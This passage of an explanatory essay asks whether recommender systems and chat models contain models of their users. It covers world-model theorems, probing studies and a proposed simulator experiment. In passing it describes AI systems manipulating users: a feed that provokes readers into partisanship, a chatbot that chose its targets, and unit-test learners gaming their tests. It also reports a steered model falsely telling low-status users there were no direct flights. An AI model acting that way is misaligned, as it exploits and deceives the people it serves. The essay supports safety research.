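An agent that can pursue many goals reveals far more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind must have learned how its environment works. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
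- The transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent always sees the current state.
- The agent takes a goal as an input and acts deterministically.
- For every goal made up of at most $n$ subgoals in sequence, the agent succeeds with at least $1 - \delta$ times the probability of the best possible agent.

By a world model they mean an estimate of every transition probability with a limited error. They show how to extract one by watching which goals the agent chooses to pursue. Suppose such an agent runs a news feed, and someone wants to know how likely a provocative article is to turn a moderate reader into a partisan:

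1. They offer the agent two ways to succeed. In both, it must show the article to the reader $n$ times, each time while the reader is moderate. One way succeeds if the reader turns partisan at most $r$ times, and the other if it happens more than $r$ times.
2. The two ways require different first actions, so the agent's first action reveals which it has chosen.
3. They repeat the offer with every $r$ from 0 to $n$ and note where the agent switches.

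If the true probability is 30% and $n = 10$, the reader turns partisan more than twice with probability 62% and more than three times with probability 35%. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than $r$" up to $r = 2$ and on "at most $r$" from $r = 3$, and this switch at 3 out of 10 reveals the 30% probability.

For a true probability $P$ and an estimate $\hat{P}$, the error is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

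With $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit on the model's error falls from 0.22 for goals of length $n = 11$ to 0.07 for $n = 101$, so competence at longer goals requires a more accurate model. For an effect with a probability of 1%, the limit at $n = 101$ is 1.5 percentage points. This is larger than the probability itself, so even a capable agent may have no information about rare reactions.

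Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result is different for myopic agents. If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must achieve immediately after its first action, its policy places no useful limits on the transition probabilities. A myopic feed has to pick the article a reader is most likely to click, but it can do this without estimating how likely the click is or how the article will affect the reader.

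### Hidden opinions and average performance

Readers' opinions are hidden, and few systems perform well on every goal. Two papers from 2026 relax these assumptions.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance on a set of test goals and allows agents to act at random. The argument treats each test as a bet between two outcomes. If one bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent whose success rate is within 5% of the best possible can choose the worse bet at most about 7% of the time. Suppose two readers with different histories have an 80% and a 20% chance of clicking on the same article. An agent that performs this well on both must bet on a click at least 93% of the time for the first reader and at most 7% of the time for the second, so its memory must distinguish them.

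This reasoning covers only the distinctions that the tests reward. It doesn't show that the agent knows why the readers differ, because different hidden dynamics can produce identical observable behavior. Even perfect transition probabilities generally don't determine how a particular person would have reacted to two different recommendations, which matters for judging influence. For example, an agent could know that an article makes 30% of moderates partisan without knowing whether a given partisan would have become one anyway.

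*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the extraction procedure to agents that randomize and can't see the full state. The procedure now requires $\delta$ below one half, since an agent that chose between the two goals by tossing a coin would reveal nothing.

Under the theorem, an agent must know about states it can't see, because its goals refer to them. For instance, an agent may be asked to make a reader partisan more than three times, though it can't tell when this has happened. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not have to know the underlying world. A recommender's reward usually consists of observations, such as clicks, so the theorem doesn't imply that the recommender must track opinions.

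### Whether the theorems cover a recommender

A typical recommender fails most of the assumptions:

- It has one fixed objective, so nobody can offer it a choice of goals.
- If its state is a growing click record, no state ever occurs twice, and the extraction procedure needs many returns to the same state. A short window of recent posts could repeat in principle, but the reader may have changed in the meantime.
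- Elections, fashions and competing apps change how people respond.
- Nobody knows how well the best possible recommender would do, so nobody can calculate $\delta$.

The theorems therefore leave open whether such a recommender contains a model of its users, because they give conditions under which a model must exist and don't cover other cases.

Even with a fixed goal, a recommender may have to learn more about its users if its catalog changes. In the earlier example, we could infer from the policy only that a click probability was above 30%, because the best alternative was worth 5.07. If the alternatives change every day, the recommender has to compare the same item with some worth 4.8 and others worth 5.5. To keep choosing well, it needs a fairly accurate value for the item, which narrows the range of click probabilities consistent with its choices.

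Chatbots come closer to the theorems' idea of a general agent, since people can give them goals in words. But the theorems apply only to the environment in which the agent is competent. A chatbot that reliably completes long programming tasks need not know how its replies change people. If a chatbot could reliably carry out long, varied instructions to change people's opinions, that ability would be much harder to explain without such knowledge.

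Richens and colleagues also note that their proof shows a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The converged value table is a simple example of containing a model without planning with it.

### What trained networks keep track of

Experiments can show what networks learn when no theorem applies. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks by Q-learning on tasks with hidden information, but never trained them to represent beliefs. They then calculated or approximated the correct belief state at each step and estimated how much information the network's internal state shared with it.

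In one task, an agent sees at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and must remember this until it gets there. For a corridor of length 50, a complete belief contains 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5, and no network below 5 bits earned the maximum reward. In another task, an agent crosses a mountain landscape guided only by noisy altitude readings. When it also had to work out which way it was facing, rewards rose sharply as the shared information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

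The researchers then added hidden variables that had no effect on reward. During training, the networks kept more information about the variables that affected reward and less about the others. By analogy, a recommender trained on later clicks might come to track only the user opinions that affect clicking.

Tracking a belief about something that changes also requires some knowledge of how it changes. The correct update is

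$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where $b(s)$ is the old probability that the user is in state $s$, $T$ gives the probability that action $a$ moves them to $s'$, and $O$ gives the probability of observing the response $o$ from someone in $s'$. If right-wing posts harden left-wing readers, an accurate belief should move toward a harder opinion as soon as the feed shows such a post, before the reader responds. A network that does this has learned part of the user dynamics. It may still be unable to predict several steps ahead or to compare posts it hasn't shown.

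These networks were small and the hidden facts simple. The measurements also show what information was present, not whether the network used it.

### User attributes in chat models

The best-known evidence that chatbots represent their users comes from *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the chat model LLaMa2Chat-13B. The best of these probes were right 94 to 98% of the time.

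The researchers also shifted the model's internal activity along directions learned by a second set of probes and checked whether its answers changed to match. GPT-4 judged that they did for 93 to 100% of the test questions across the four attributes. In one case, the model had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

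*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that the probes' accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model. Language models wrote the test conversations, with instructions to make the user's attribute show. A plain classifier that counts short sequences of words or characters in the text, with no access to the chat model's activity, was right 92 to 98% of the time. The probes may therefore have been reading clues from the text that were still present in the activity, without the chat model having drawn any conclusion about the user.

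This criticism doesn't undermine the shifted answers, which are separate evidence that the directions can influence what the model writes. But pushing a model toward words associated with poverty could change its answers even if it didn't normally use that direction to keep track of users.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the problem by using mostly real conversations and adversarial prompts, and by studying what the model concludes about a user rather than who the user is. They ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. They then compress the model's internal activity after the conversation into 128 numbers and insert these into a second copy of the model, which has seen only the question. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy gives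 the same answers as the first.

In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the 128 numbers changed the answers in the intended direction 78% of the time, compared with 21% for editing the full internal activity by the same amount and 13% for random edits. The advantage over editing the full activity was smaller in two other models. The edits were not very precise, since answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time.

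The study also supports the concern about artificial conversations. Probes trained on explicit statements about the user scored 0.98 or higher on similar statements, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.4 on conclusions drawn from natural conversations.

This is fairly good evidence that chat models form usable representations of their users. The 13 attributes include emotional state and trust in AI, which might help a system influence someone. But these attributes describe the user's current state, and a model can represent that someone is stressed without representing that a certain reply would make them more dependent on it. Holmov and colleagues leave to future work how these representations develop over long interactions.

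### The best case for each answer

The evidence that exploiting users doesn't require a model of them comes from working examples, such as the unit-test learners and the chatbot that chose its targets by their favorite color. Even the political feed's three-phase strategy could be a set of fixed reactions, like showing right-wing posts to anyone who has clicked mostly on left-wing ones, then switching back after seven posts.

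The case for needing a model rests on scale and variety. Real platforms have millions of items, and most users' histories are unique, so a system can't store a separate reaction for each situation and has to generalize from people it has seen to people it hasn't. The networks that Lambrechts and colleagues trained developed beliefs under that kind of pressure, though they weren't explicitly trained to. The more goals, catalogs and kinds of people a system can handle, the more its choices must reflect its users' dynamics.

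Someone who thinks exploiting users doesn't require a model of them can reply that generalizing to new users doesn't require predicting how they will change. A network might learn that people with certain histories are worth provoking, and extend this to similar people, without representing what provocation does to them. This is plausible for a system with one objective and a stable population, but less convincing for one that quickly adjusts its strategy when people react in a new way or when it receives a new goal.

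### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test these explanations in a simulator where they know how users' preferences change. Suppose opposing posts strengthen the views of half the simulated readers and weaken the views of the rest. Both groups start with the same click rates, so only a reader's reactions reveal which group they belong to. The researchers train a recurrent network to maximize clicks over a long session, and train a comparison network on readers whose preferences never change. If the first network learns to show opposing posts only to the readers whose views they strengthen, three tests could help explain how it does so.

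The first is to probe for a predicted change instead of a current attribute. Before each recommendation, the probe tries to read from the network's internal activity how much an opposing post would alter the reader's later clicks. Garg proposes judging such a score against a *floor*, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a *ceiling*, which is what the full input can predict:

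$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

If click counts explain 20% of the variation in how readers change, the full history explains 70%, and the probe explains 60%, then the probe has recovered 80% of the gap between click counts and the full history. The test is uninformative if that gap is close to zero. This would happen if all readers changed in the same way, or if their histories barely revealed their type, so the simulation needs two clearly different groups of readers.

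In the second test, researchers edit the prediction and leave the click record unchanged. If the network relies on the prediction, changing "will harden" to "will soften" should stop the provocation, while random edits of the same size should not. Researchers could also edit the predicted effect of a single kind of post. A planner should then revise every plan that includes such a post, even if the post comes several steps later, whereas a system that relies on learned values has no separate prediction of this kind to edit.

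The third is to freeze the network and give it readers with altered dynamics, such as people who harden only after three opposing posts or never change at all. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| What guides the network | Probe for predicted change | Editing the prediction | Readers who never change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model | Well above the floor | Revises whole plans | Stops provoking if the model updates from their reactions |
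| Belief state with learned values | Above the floor where the difference affected reward | Changes the next choice if the edit alters the belief | Stops if they resemble readers who softened in training |
| Fixed reactions | Near the floor | Little more effect than random edits | Continues provoking |

No single column would be enough evidence on its own, but agreement among all three would be much stronger. A network might keep provoking unchanging readers because its planning model is wrong and can't update, and a probe might miss information stored in an unusual form.

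On a working platform, researchers don't know the true dynamics, so they would first have to estimate them from randomized recommendations to give the probe something reliable to predict.
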